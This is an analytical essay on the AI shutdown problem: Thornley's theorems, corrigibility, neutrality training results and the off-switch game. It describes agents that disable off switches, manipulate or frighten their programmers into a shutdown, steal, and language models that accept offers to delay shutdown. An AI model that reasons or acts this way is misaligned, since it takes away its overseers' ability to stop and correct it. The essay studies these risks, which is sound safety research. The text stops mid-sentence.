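# Whether shutdownability and usefulness conflict when usefulness is judged by the principal's interests

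## The case that a stop button costs usefulness

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that people can switch off and that also does useful work. It concerns capable agents. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, contrasts them with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which does not know that anyone could shut it down and could not prevent it. Whether MuZero stops depends only on the people running it. An agent that can run code, send messages or copy itself to another server may be able to interfere with shutdown, in which case whether it stops depends partly on its goals.

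In AI, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell applies the word to thermostats and corporations as well as robots, and notes that it does not imply acting on behalf of someone else. When an agent does act for someone, its principal is the person or group that it serves and that may stop it. Economists use the same terms for an employee and an employer, and study how the employer can give the employee a reason to do the job well. Russell points out that a robot, unlike an employee, has no interests of its own.

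An objective is the result an agent works towards. A utility function expresses an objective in numbers by scoring how desirable each possible outcome is. The expected value of an action is the average of those scores, weighted by each outcome's probability. For example, a robot whose objective is to fetch coffee might score a delivered coffee as 1 and anything else as 0. If the robot has a 90% chance of delivering the coffee, setting out has an expected value of 0.9. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people write down the objective and the machine picks the action with the highest expected value.

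### Why a fixed objective is a reason to stay switched on

Suppose the robot's 10% chance of failing to fetch the coffee is the chance that somebody switches it off on the way. If the robot can disable its off switch before it leaves, doing so raises the expected value of the trip from 0.9 to 1, so disabling the switch is the better plan unless it lowers the value by more than 0.1 in some other way. The robot needs no fear of death or goal of survival to reach this result, because staying on makes it more likely to fetch the coffee. Thornley quotes Russell's short version from 2019: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

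The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made the argument at a conference in 2008, using a chess robot instead of the coffee example. Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that a robot that is turned off plays no more chess, so any action that lets this happen has very low utility by the robot's own scoring, and the robot will act strongly to prevent it. Omohundro (2016) reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a nine-year-old nephew easily follows the logic.

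Correcting the objective runs into the same obstacle. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that maximizes one utility function and then learns that its programmers meant to give it another. Learning this does not make the agent welcome the correction, because it still ranks outcomes by its current function, and a future in which it pursues something else ranks poorly by that function.

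"Almost any objective" is a fair description if the agent has a single task and cares about nothing else. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, a 2013 essay on Omohundro's site, describes self-protection more cautiously, as a tendency that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts it. The philosopher David Thorstad puts more emphasis on the exception in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), arguing that an agent may have many goals, and that the fact that survival serves one of them does not show that it serves the whole set. If respect for human wishes is among those goals and carries enough weight, stopping may serve the agent's goals better overall. The self-preservation argument therefore depends on a premise about what the agent values and how much. The coffee robot satisfies that premise because its designers gave it no goal other than coffee.

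### What the shutdown problem asks for

Soares and colleagues gave the name "corrigible" to an agent that cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, and they listed four conditions that such an agent must at least meet:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to report the breakage.
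4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, including when it modifies itself or builds new agents.

The same paper has a separate list of five desiderata, and later writers sometimes confuse the two. Nayebi (2026), for example, defines corrigibility by paraphrasing the five. The desiderata are requirements for a utility function in a small model with a shutdown button. The function must make the agent shut down when someone presses the button, give it no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and lead it to build other agents only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands. The fifth desideratum is that the agent should otherwise maximize the utility function that the programmers wrote as a first attempt at stating their goals. Soares and colleagues call that first attempt potentially flawed and therefore untrusted. They also notice a tension between the last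 two desiderata, because keeping every new subsystem stoppable takes time and effort that the agent could spend on the task. They leave open how much it should spend.

A short calculation in the paper explains the ban on causing a shutdown. Suppose the agent receives its ordinary task score if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. If that reward is too low, the agent will accept a loss to keep the button from being pressed, and if it is too high, the agent will accept a loss to get the button pressed. In the second case, an agent that can't reach the button might deliberately do something harmful to frighten its programmers into pressing it.

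Thornley condenses this into the task of designing agents that (1) shut down when a shutdown button is pressed, (2) do not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and (3) "otherwise pursue goals competently". Parts (1) and (2) together amount to shutdownability, with the button press standing for the principal's request to shut down. Part (3) is what Thornley means by "useful", and later work has kept it. Thorstad repeats part (3) word for word but drops the ban on causing shutdown, unwilling to assume that an agent on course for catastrophe does wrong to encourage its own shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses nearly the same wording, with "effectively" in place of "competently".

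### Thornley's three theorems

One can build a useless agent that stops on request, but Thornley's theorems concern agents that are good at something. They suggest that the qualities that make an agent good at its job also give it reasons to tamper with the stop button. Words like "prefers" are shorthand here for the agent acting as if it ranked some prospects above others.

In the first theorem's setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. Suppose that probability is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one. Suppose also that the agent scores continuing to run at 10 and shutting down at 2. The expected scores are then 6 for leaving the button alone, 9.2 for trying to prevent a press, and 2.8 for trying to cause one. If the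 scores for running and shutting down are swapped, trying to cause a press has the highest expected score.

Thornley proves the general result without assuming that the agent assigns scores at all. The proof needs six conditions, most of them modest:

- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
- Its preferences are transitive, so that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
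- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- It does not mind probability moving between prospects that it ranks equally.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

Any agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and to cause the press if it prefers the button pressed.

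An agent with no preference about whether the button is pressed would avoid this problem, but the second theorem shows that such neutrality is hard to achieve if the agent's preferences are complete. Completeness means that, given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal, so that the smallest improvement to either would make the agent prefer it. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It might have a short run or a long run, depending on when somebody shuts it down, and in either it might discover from zero to five facts. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. Suppose it ranks a short run with three facts equal to a long run with two. It prefers a long run with three facts to a long run with two, so it must also prefer the long run with three to the short run with three. By the same reasoning, each short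 run can tie with at most one long run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and at most six of them can be ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30. Thornley grants that real agents will have less tidy preferences, but an agent that discriminates finely between outcomes will often care whether somebody presses the button.

Both results ignore what an agent gives up by tampering with the button, such as time it could spend on its task. The third theorem shows that a patient agent, meaning one willing to accept less now for more later, may still accept that loss to delay shutdown. Suppose the fact-finder is patient enough to prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down right after the first step and idling for one more step, finding no facts, before it shuts down. Then it prefers "nothing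 now, 101 facts next, then shutdown" to "50 facts now, then shutdown". It would give up all 50 facts, along with whatever resources it would have used to find them, to delay shutdown by one step.

The general theorem still assumes completeness, transitivity and the condition about other options, and it also assumes that a number can represent how well the agent does at each step. For every trade between present and future that a patient agent would accept, there is then a case in which it would sacrifice something early to prevent or cause a later shutdown. The more patient the agent, the larger the sacrifice. Strictly, the proof establishes only how the agent ranks whole histories. Thornley says this ranking suggests that the agent would use real resources to influence the button, but a given agent may never have an opportunity worth the sacrifice.

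A designer could make the agent impatient, but this solves the problem only if tampering with the button always requires a greater sacrifice than the agent would make. An agent with no patience at all would take whatever scored best at the next step, and since a step lasts only as long as one action, Thornley expects it to appear to be "flailing wildly". Each increase in patience makes an agent more capable but also increases what it would sacrifice to control the button. This tradeoff between patience and shutdownability is the most exact form of the claim that a stop button reduces usefulness.

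Another option is to train the agent to dislike tampering with the button, which would break the last of the six conditions. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. An agent that has learned not to block a person's path to the button may still use misleading arguments, decoy buttons or promises, and a dislike strong enough to prevent tampering in training may fail when the agent stands to gain much more. One can be sure that an agent will leave the button alone only if it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley examined them and found none whose violation would clearly help and clearly leave the agent useful.

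Thorstad objects to the first theorem on different grounds. In Thornley's model, the agent compares continuing to run with shutting down, without anyone having asked it to stop. If a person can ask it to stop before it chooses, the request is evidence that continuing will end badly, because people seldom interrupt a machine for no reason. An agent that preferred to keep running may then prefer to shut down, so it can meet all six of Thornley's conditions and still stop. This works only if the agent counts what is bad for people as bad. Thorstad thinks those who fear shutdown resistance need to argue that agents will lack this concern, at least where a catastrophe is at stake.

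### The reply, and three questions it raises

Russell would build that concern in from the start. The standard model of AI, Russell argues, applies to machines an idea of intelligence borrowed from human beings, who, unlike machines, are entitled to pursue their own objectives. Russell proposes instead a machine whose only objective is to realize human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do, including reaching for the off switch. Russell cites a result from the off-switch game, a small formal model of this situation, that such a machine has no incentive to stop people from switching it off and may have a positive incentive to let them.

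If that is right, the trouble lies in part (3) of the problem statement. "Pursue goals competently" measures task performance, or how well the agent achieves the objective it was given, as written. The reply puts usefulness to the principal in its place: the expected value of the agent's behaviour by the principal's interests, including what is gained or lost by stopping it. (*Human Control* (2023) had already judged solutions to the shutdown problem by expected human utility.)

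The coffee robot shows how far task performance and the principal's interests can differ as measures of usefulness. Suppose a coffee is worth 1 to the principal, and on one trip in ten the principal switches the robot off because it is about to knock over something worth 5. On task performance, the stoppable robot averages 0.9 per trip and the unstoppable one averages 1. By the principal's interests, the stoppable robot still averages 0.9, but the unstoppable one averages 0.5 because it delivers every coffee and does the damage on one trip in ten. If the principal had instead pressed the switch by accident, with nothing in the way, the unstoppable robot would be better by both measures.

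So changing the measure does not settle the matter by itself. It replaces one claim with three questions:

1. Does a stoppable agent do more for its principal?
2. Would an agent that pursues the principal's interests choose to remain stoppable?
3. Does either answer survive mistakes in building the agent?

Whether a stop button benefits the principal depends on its results, whatever the agent's motives. A switch that cuts the power can be worth having even on a machine that would rather keep running. What the agent would choose depends on its own beliefs, including how good it thinks the principal's judgement is. If an agent devoted to its principal concluded that the principal was about to press the button by accident, its devotion would give it a reason to block the press.

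An agent that seems well designed can still resist shutdown if its programmers make a mistake in building it. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell a machine to maximize people's internal satisfaction and leave it uncertain about what satisfies them. The programmers expect that if the machine does something alarming, they can just tell it they are dissatisfied. The machine starts learning whether opiates or stimulants work better. It is uncertain about human preferences, as Russell recommends, and it learns from people, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging them.

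## Choosing a measure of usefulness

The unstoppable coffee robot beat the stoppable one on task performance but was less useful to the principal. Researchers who write about shutdown also use a third measure, the Usefulness score, which compares how well an agent did with the best it could have done in a run of the same length. An agent can do well on one of the three measures and badly on another.

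### A score that ignores how long the agent runs

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins on small grids. Each run ends after a set number of moves, which represents shutdown, but every grid has a button that postpones the end. An agent that learns only to collect as many coins as possible will press the button whenever the extra moves would let it collect more coins, and a more capable agent with the same habit might resist shutdown. So the team trained agents to choose at random between a short run and a long one, and then to do as well as they could in the run they chose.

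Such an agent gives up coins every time it chooses a short run. Cullen and colleagues concede that the expected number of coins would come closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. But an agent could get top marks for coins only by preferring long runs, which is the preference the training is supposed to remove. They therefore grade their agents by a score that Thornley, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, had proposed with four coauthors:

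$$\text{Usefulness}(\pi)=\sum_{l}\Pr(L=l\mid\pi)\;\frac{E_{\pi}(C\mid L=l)}{\max_{\pi'}E_{\pi'}(C\mid L=l)}$$

Here π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), L is the length of the run, and C is the value of the coins the agent collects. For each length, the fraction is the agent's average coin value in runs of that length divided by the highest average that any policy could get in runs of that length. The sum averages these fractions, weighting each by how often the agent's run has that length.

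Suppose the best coin an agent can collect is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one. An agent that chooses each length half the time and always takes the best coin scores 0.5 × 2/2 + 0.5 × 4/4 = 1. An agent that always chooses the same length, whether short or long, also scores 1 if it takes the best coin. An agent loses points only for collecting less than it could have in a run of the length it chose. If it chose each length half the time but took the best coin in long runs and nothing in short ones, it would score 0.5.

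A companion score, Neutrality, tracks how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available lengths:

$$\text{Neutrality}(\pi)=-\sum_{l}\Pr(L=l\mid\pi)\,\log_2\Pr(L=l\mid\pi)$$

This is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable a random choice is. When two lengths are available, it is 0 for an agent that always picks the same one and 1 for an agent that picks each one half the time.

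To produce neutral agents, the team had each agent play the same grid 32 times in a row and gave it less reward for a run length the more often it had already chosen that length. This worked fairly well on grids the agents had not seen. With two standard learning algorithms, the neutral agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 on Neutrality, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. The neutral agents also scored higher on Usefulness, at 0.74 with both algorithms against 0.67 and 0.64, although the ordinary agents had done better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the neutral agents from fitting the training grids too closely. An efficient short run scores the same on Usefulness as an efficient long one, so the higher score does not mean that the neutral agents collected more coins.

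The training partly carries over to language models. In October 2026 Cullen and colleagues replaced their first language-model results after finding that the order of the answer options had caused part of them. The new experiments used four open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Each prompt described a job, such as analysing a dataset for an economist, and let the model choose when to shut down and how good its work would be. After neutral training, the models scored at least 0.99 on Usefulness and between 0.65 and 0.88 on Neutrality. Models trained only on task score reached at most 0.06 on Neutrality.

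A harder test let the models make a late shutdown more likely. In one prompt, a legal summary would score 3 if shutdown came early and 9 if it came late, and the chance of a late shutdown was 35%. The model could raise that chance to 75% by working on a script, but it would then lose 2 points whenever shutdown came. Doing so raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that only maximizes task performance should accept. A neutral model should decline, because the script lowers its score at either shutdown time. Models accepted such offers 5 to 20 percentage points less often after neutral training than after ordinary training. All four neutrally trained models still accepted at least about two thirds of the time, so they were not indifferent to shutdown here, despite scoring high on Usefulness and Neutrality on the simpler prompts.

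### What a longer run is worth

Thorstad thinks that neutral agents give up too much to stay neutral, and illustrates this with a grid where a run lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses the button. Suppose the agent can reach one coin in two moves and two coins in five moves. The table compares three policies, under each of which the agent collects every coin it can in the time it has. In the last column, each coin is worth 1 to the principal, and something goes wrong after the second move, such as the agent blocking a fire door, which subtracts 5.

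| Policy | Usefulness | Neutrality | Average coins | Value to the principal if running on costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press the button | 1 | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| Press it half the time | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Never press it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three policies get the maximum score for Usefulness, though one of them collects twice as many coins as another. The gap in coins would be much larger if a long run offered 100 coins instead of two. The agent that always pressed would then collect 100, and the neutral agent 50.5 on average. Thorstad notes that a grid designer can make this loss as large as they like. An agent that presses half the time still keeps at least half of the coins it could have collected, but an agent choosing among ten run lengths with equal probability might keep only about a tenth.

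Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a person who makes a bad argument for not paying taxes, which is that he will be better off having kept the money whether or not he goes to jail. The argument assumes that whether he goes to jail is already settled, but not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the neutral agent does as well as it can in each possible run and ignores that it could have a longer one.

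This complaint is correct about task performance, but whether the principal loses anything depends on why the run was going to end. In Thorstad's grid, nobody has a reason to end the run after two moves, so the extra coins are pure gain. If the limit was there to keep the fire door clear, the agent that collects the most coins is the worst of the three for its principal, as the last column shows. The neutral agent comes second either way, giving up half the benefit of a longer run if the run should continue, or doing half the damage if it should not.

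The grid also has no principal who could grant the agent more time. If there is a principal who can see that a longer run would be worthwhile, the agent doesn't need to extend the run on its own. The loss that Thorstad describes is then limited to cases where the principal is absent or doesn't know how valuable the extra time is.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, argues that deployed agents will rarely choose the length of a run directly, and will instead choose between actions that make an early shutdown more or less likely. Given some further conditions, an agent with no preference between runs of different lengths would act as if it could not change the odds of early shutdown. It could still invest for the long term, as a person might if they were certain they could not affect when they would die.

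Such a person might also be reckless, and Thornley gives an example in which the measures differ. An agent can add $1 to its user's bank account by working or $2 by stealing. If it works, there is a 1% chance of shutdown straight afterwards, and if it steals, the chance is 99%. If it is still running, it earns the user another $100. Working brings in $100 on average and stealing $3. But whether shutdown comes early or late, stealing brings in a dollar more, so the neutral agent steals. By the formula above, stealing scores a perfect 1 for Usefulness and working about 0.985.

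Thornley accepts this as a drawback but replies that the user can still shut the thief down and retrain it to count theft as a loss. An agent with bad goals that resisted shutdown would be worse. That is a reason to want the switch, and it may well be enough reason to want a neutral agent. But the Usefulness score is still not a guide to what the user gets, which in this example is $97 less on average than an honest agent would have earned.

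### Before and after a request

When the principal asks the agent to stop, the agent's preferences may change, but task performance and the Usefulness score do not. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks something up on a walk and drops it on command. The dog prefers eating the thing to not eating it, but given that its owner has told it to drop it, it prefers dropping it. Thorstad calls the first preference unconditional and the second conditional, and takes Thornley's first theorem to cover only unconditional preferences.

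The coffee robot illustrates Thorstad's point that a request to stop is evidence of trouble. Suppose the robot values a coffee at 1, a breakage at −5 and stopping at 0, and initially estimates a 10% chance of a breakage. Fetching the coffee then has an expected value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the robot prefers to fetch it. If the principal shouts "stop" and the robot raises its estimate to 90%, the expected value falls to 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, so it prefers to stop.

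The reversal could also happen without any news about breakages if the agent cares about defying a request as such. It would then violate the last of Thornley's six conditions, because it cares whether it tampered with the button after someone asked it to shut down.

Thornley can answer that both routes assume the agent will care about the request, which is the point in doubt. A robot that values only coffee may learn from the shout that something is about to break, but it still assigns a value of 1 to carrying on. Thornley agrees that an agent that always did what people wanted would shut down whenever they wanted, but doubts that anyone can count on building one. Human preferences are complicated, and the engineers who train today's most capable systems have little idea how those systems work internally.

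Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who fear resistance. He replies that a dog is not always obedient either, "but he will not eat me", and that an agent that sometimes disobeys is likewise far from one that would cause a catastrophe after a clear warning.

The dog example shows that an agent can prefer to carry on and still be ready to stop. Neither the example nor Thornley's theorems indicate how many artificial agents will be like that, so what a particular agent prefers when left alone is weak evidence of what it will do when asked.

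### Whether the principal's interests settle the matter by definition

Defining "useful" as "good for the principal" doesn't settle whether usefulness conflicts with shutdownability, even when the principal decides when to stop the agent. It would rule out a conflict if principals stopped their agents only when stopping was best for them, but people press buttons by accident and misread what they see.

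*Human Control* calls an agent beneficial if the human's expected utility is at least zero, where zero stands for a neutral outcome. An agent that always shuts down on request may still fail that test. The proof that such an agent is beneficial also assumes that the human asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and that shutting down does no harm on average. Either assumption can fail, because the human may not be watching and switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous. An agent could even satisfy the first assumption by making itself indispensable, so that stopping it is always worse than letting it run and a careful human never has reason to ask. Whether a particular agent that shuts down on request serves its principal's interests is therefore an empirical question.

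By definition, an agent that perfectly maximised its principal's interests would score highest by those interests. This doesn't help a designer. *Human Control* points out that if the human's utility function were available, one could build an agent to maximise it, and instructions would be nearly unnecessary. Usefulness to the principal is a measure for whoever judges the agent, and they have to estimate it from evidence.

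The charge of triviality fits the other two measures better, because adopting either one decides much of the question in advance. If usefulness is judged by the agent's objective, an off switch can only reduce it or make no difference, because an agent already following the best plan it can find can't, by its own estimate, have its expected score raised by an outside stop. The Usefulness score has the opposite bias. It compares each run only with runs of the same length, so being shut down early never lowers the agent's score.

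Counting control as good in itself can also rig the measure of usefulness to the principal. *Human Control* describes a chatbot whose user may or may not benefit from talking to it. The chatbot manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but it has worked out what the user values and shuts down whenever that is better for the user. Its shutdown decisions are therefore all correct, but if the user wants to be obeyed, the same behaviour scores −1, which is worse than the 0 for shutting down.

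People do value control in this way, and they may be right to. But an analyst who can add any amount for it can make any off switch look useful. When the principal stops the coffee robot by accident, they lose a coffee worth 1. If the analyst values being obeyed at 2, even that accident counts as a success. Usefulness to the principal should therefore count only how much a stop improves or worsens the outcome, and any value placed on control itself should be stated separately.

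### Orders, wishes and interests

A principal's commands, current wants and best interests can all differ. For example, a manager whose agent pays the company's bills might lean on the keyboard and send the stop command without noticing. The manager wants the bills paid today, and paying them tomorrow would cost 200 in late fees. But the next bill is a forgery for 10,000 that neither the manager nor the agent has spotted, and an accountant would catch it if payment waited a day.

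The agent should stop if we judge usefulness by the manager's orders, but carry on if we judge it by the manager's present wishes, since the command was a slip. It should also stop if we judge usefulness by the manager's considered interests, meaning what the manager would want after learning the facts and thinking them over, because the delay saves 9,800 on balance. If the bill had been genuine, carrying on would have been in the manager's considered interests too, because stopping would have wasted 200.

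Nobody in the example knows which kind of day it is, so the measure has to be an expected value. If one day in fifty has a forged bill of that size in the queue, obeying accidental commands breaks even, because a 2% chance of saving 10,000 is worth 200, the cost of the delay. If forgeries are more common, a company does better with an agent that obeys accidental commands. The probabilities should be the best estimates available to the person judging the agent, not the agent's own, because an agent that was certain none of the bills were forged would value every accidental stop at −200, however often the accountant found a forgery the next day.

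Orders are the easiest of the three to check, since a log can record whether the agent stopped when told to. They are the right standard for shutdownability, which is about what the agent does on request, but would be a bad one for usefulness. If an agent were useful exactly to the extent that it followed orders, a stoppable agent would be more useful than an unstoppable one by definition, and the charge of triviality would be fair. Present wishes are a better standard, but they are unreliable when the principal is mistaken about the facts, as the manager is about the forged bill. Considered interests avoid both problems but are much harder to observe, and an agent that acts on its own theory of them may override a sensible order.

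People's wishes also change over time. Thornley mentions that people might align an agent with the particular things they want now, and later want something else. Suppose a family trains a household agent to keep the garden immaculate, but a year later would rather let the garden grow wild. The agent may keep mowing. Shutting it down is a loss by the wishes it learned, but it helps the family by their current wishes, because they can replace an agent that has become a nuisance with a newly trained one.

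A principal may also be a group whose members want different things. Thornley assumes for simplicity that all humans want the same things, while acknowledging that this is false. Without that assumption, stopping the agent may serve one member's interests and damage another's, so somebody has to decide how to weigh those interests before the expected value is meaningful. People outside the group count only as far as the principal cares about them. *Human Control* warns that users may make harmful requests and that designers must then limit the users' control. An agent can therefore be very useful to its principal even when other people have good reason to want it stopped.

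## Calculating what an off switch is worth to the principal

An agent that has thought of something to do for its principal, but isn't sure the principal would want it, can go ahead, drop the idea, or propose it and leave the principal able to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this choice, the off-switch game that Russell cites, and uses it to calculate what the switch is worth.

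### The off-switch game

The players are a human, who is the principal, and a robot. The robot has an action in mind whose value to the human is U. Switching off has a value of 0, so U measures how much better or worse the action is than doing nothing. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling the off switch
- switch itself off
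- defer, which means telling the human what it would like to do and waiting for the human to switch it off or let it proceed

| Robot's choice | Payoff if the human would switch it off | Payoff if the human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 0 | U |

These payoffs are the human's, and the robot's only goal is to maximize them, so the two players have the same interests but different information. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human can't write down a correct utility function but can still tell whether this particular action is worth stopping. They add that even a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly might need the switch, because the human may know a fact about the world that the robot doesn't.

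Let π be the probability that the human lets the action proceed, which may depend on U. Deferring pays U if the action proceeds and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is E[πU], where E stands for the average over the robot's uncertainty. Without consulting the human, the best the robot can do is the larger of E[U], from acting at once, and 0, from switching off. The value of deference is the difference:

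$$\Delta = E[\pi U]-\max(E[U],\,0)$$

If Δ is positive, deferring is better than both alternatives. If it is negative, at least one of them is better than deferring.

### Why deferring to a rational human never loses

In this model, a rational human lets the action proceed if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Deferring to the human therefore yields U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad.

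Compared with acting at once, deferring makes a difference only when the action is bad, and then it saves the whole loss. The average saving is E[max(−U, 0)]. Compared with switching off, it makes a difference only when the action is good, and the average gain is E[max(U, 0)]. Since Δ compares deferring with the better of the two alternatives, it equals the smaller of these amounts:

$$\Delta=\min\big(E[\max(U,0)],\;E[\max(-U,0)]\big)$$

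Neither amount can be negative, so neither can Δ. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, both amounts are positive and so is Δ. This is the paper's first theorem. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version where the human sends the robot a signal about their preferences, and proves again that a robot facing a fully rational human never disables the switch.

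For example, suppose an agent offers to delete a folder of old files. With probability 0.8 the files are all junk, and deleting them is worth 10 to the principal. Otherwise the principal still needs one of them, and deleting them is worth −20. Deleting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent defers to a principal who knows which files matter, the deletion goes ahead only if the files are junk, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Δ is therefore 8 − 4 = 4, which is the average damage that the principal's veto prevents.

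The switch is also useful when the agent's idea is bad on average. If the chance of junk were only 0.5, deleting at once would be worth −5, so an agent that could not defer should do nothing, which is worth 0. Deferring would be worth 5, because the principal would approve the deletion in the half of cases where it helps. The agent therefore has no reason to switch itself off in this game. The agents that Soares and colleagues studied could have such a reason, because they received a fixed reward for shutting down that might be set too high.

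*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. In the first version, Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. In the second version, the range is −10 to 90, and Rob is more confident, with a 90% chance that she would like the hotel. Booking is now worth 40 and asking 40.5, so asking is still better, but only by 0.5.

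Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is also 10, Δ is about 0.8. Doubling the standard deviation to 20 raises Δ to about 4. A switch is worth more when the robot is less sure of its action's value, and less when the average is further from zero.

The assumption that the human is rational is a strong one. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that leaving shutdown to people works only if they can judge well whether to stop the system and then act on that judgement. They may find the system hard to assess, or be tempted to keep it running for its benefits. The original paper has a second theorem about humans who sometimes make the wrong choice.

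### Treating the human like lightning

Uncertainty gives an agent a reason to keep its switch only because the agent can learn about its objective from the principal's decision. An agent that can't learn anything more about its objective behaves exactly as if the objective were the average of the possibilities. In that situation, the file-deleting agent would treat the deletion as worth 4 and go ahead.

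Suppose instead that the agent regards a press of the switch as a random event. Then π is a fixed probability p, independent of U, and deferring is worth p × E[U]. This lies between 0 and E[U], so it never exceeds the larger of the two. If p is 0.8 in the file example, deferring is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and Δ is −0.8.

A rational principal would also let the deletion proceed 80% of the time, and deferring to that principal is worth 8. The whole difference of 4.8 arises because a rational principal stops all of the harmful deletions and none of the others, whereas lightning stops both kinds at the same rate.

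So shutdownability and usefulness conflict again, at least by the agent's own estimate, even though the agent cares only about its principal's interests. An agent has a reason to disable the switch if it expects its action to do good on average and thinks of the switch as a source of random failure. The coffee robot with its 10% chance of interruption is in the same position. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that agents will resist human override, but limits this argument to agents like these, which treat their goal as settled and human intervention as interference rather than correction.

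A robot that is certain of U has a similar problem. With U known, the formula becomes Δ = πU − max(U, 0), which gives two cases:

$$\Delta=\begin{cases}-(1-\pi)\,U & \text{if } U\ge 0\\ \pi\,U & \text{if } U<0\end{cases}$$

Δ cannot be positive in either case, because it is the loss from the human sometimes stopping a good action or sometimes allowing a bad one. Unless U = 0, in which case all three options tie, Δ is zero only if the human always makes the right choice. This is the paper's Corollary 1. The equation printed in its proof swaps the two cases, which would make Δ never negative and contradict the corollary, but the corollary is correct.

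Even with a rational human, a robot that is certain of an action's value is only indifferent to keeping its off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes Δ as positive in this case, but it is exactly zero. Any doubt about the human's rationality makes Δ negative. If the file-deleting agent is sure that the deletion is worth 10, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the principal will stop it by mistake, Δ is −0.1. That would be enough reason to bypass the switch if doing so had no downside.

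### What the theorem answers

The average in Δ can use either of two sets of probabilities. If it uses the agent's own, Δ measures the agent's incentive to defer, which bears on the second of the three questions, whether an agent that pursues its principal's interests would choose to remain stoppable. The theorem shows that it would, provided that the agent believes its principal is rational and that its own action could be either good or bad.

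When Δ is calculated with the probabilities of whoever is judging the agent, it measures what the switch is worth to the principal, which answers the first question. The answer is again yes if the principal really is rational, and it hardly depends on the probabilities, because deferring to a rational principal is at least as good as acting or switching off, whatever U turns out to be.

The theorem assumes that the designers have built a robot that aims at the human's interests and treats the human's decision as evidence about those interests. It therefore doesn't answer the third question, whether these results still hold if the designers make mistakes in building the agent.

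The two readings of Δ can differ widely. Suppose the file-deleting agent is wrongly certain that every file is junk. It would estimate that deferring adds nothing at best, while someone who knows that one such folder in five contains a file the principal needs would value the switch at 4. An overconfident agent therefore has little reason to keep the switch, even when its principal has good reason to want it.

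Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a designer whose robot will serve an unknown customer and receive a noisy indication of what that customer wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Making it less confident than that, as a designer might be tempted to do, strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. They concluded that designing a system to accept shutdown will probably make it less valuable.

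That conclusion is broader than the result supports. The robot in this model loses value because it underuses its information about the customer and so chooses its proposals badly. The customer can use the switch to block a bad proposal but not to get a better one. A robot that is as uncertain as its evidence warrants doesn't lose value this way.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps and contains the off-switch game as a special case. At each step the AI either acts or asks for oversight. Its incentive to ask comes from the rewards it has learned to expect, so the incentive to defer doesn't have to come from uncertainty.

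### Deferring as free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a result about the value of information that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good showed that someone who maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free information before deciding. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and adds that Frank Ramsey had also anticipated it in an unpublished note.

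In symbols, let f stand for the available actions and e for the things the person might learn, each with probability p(e). Good's theorem is then

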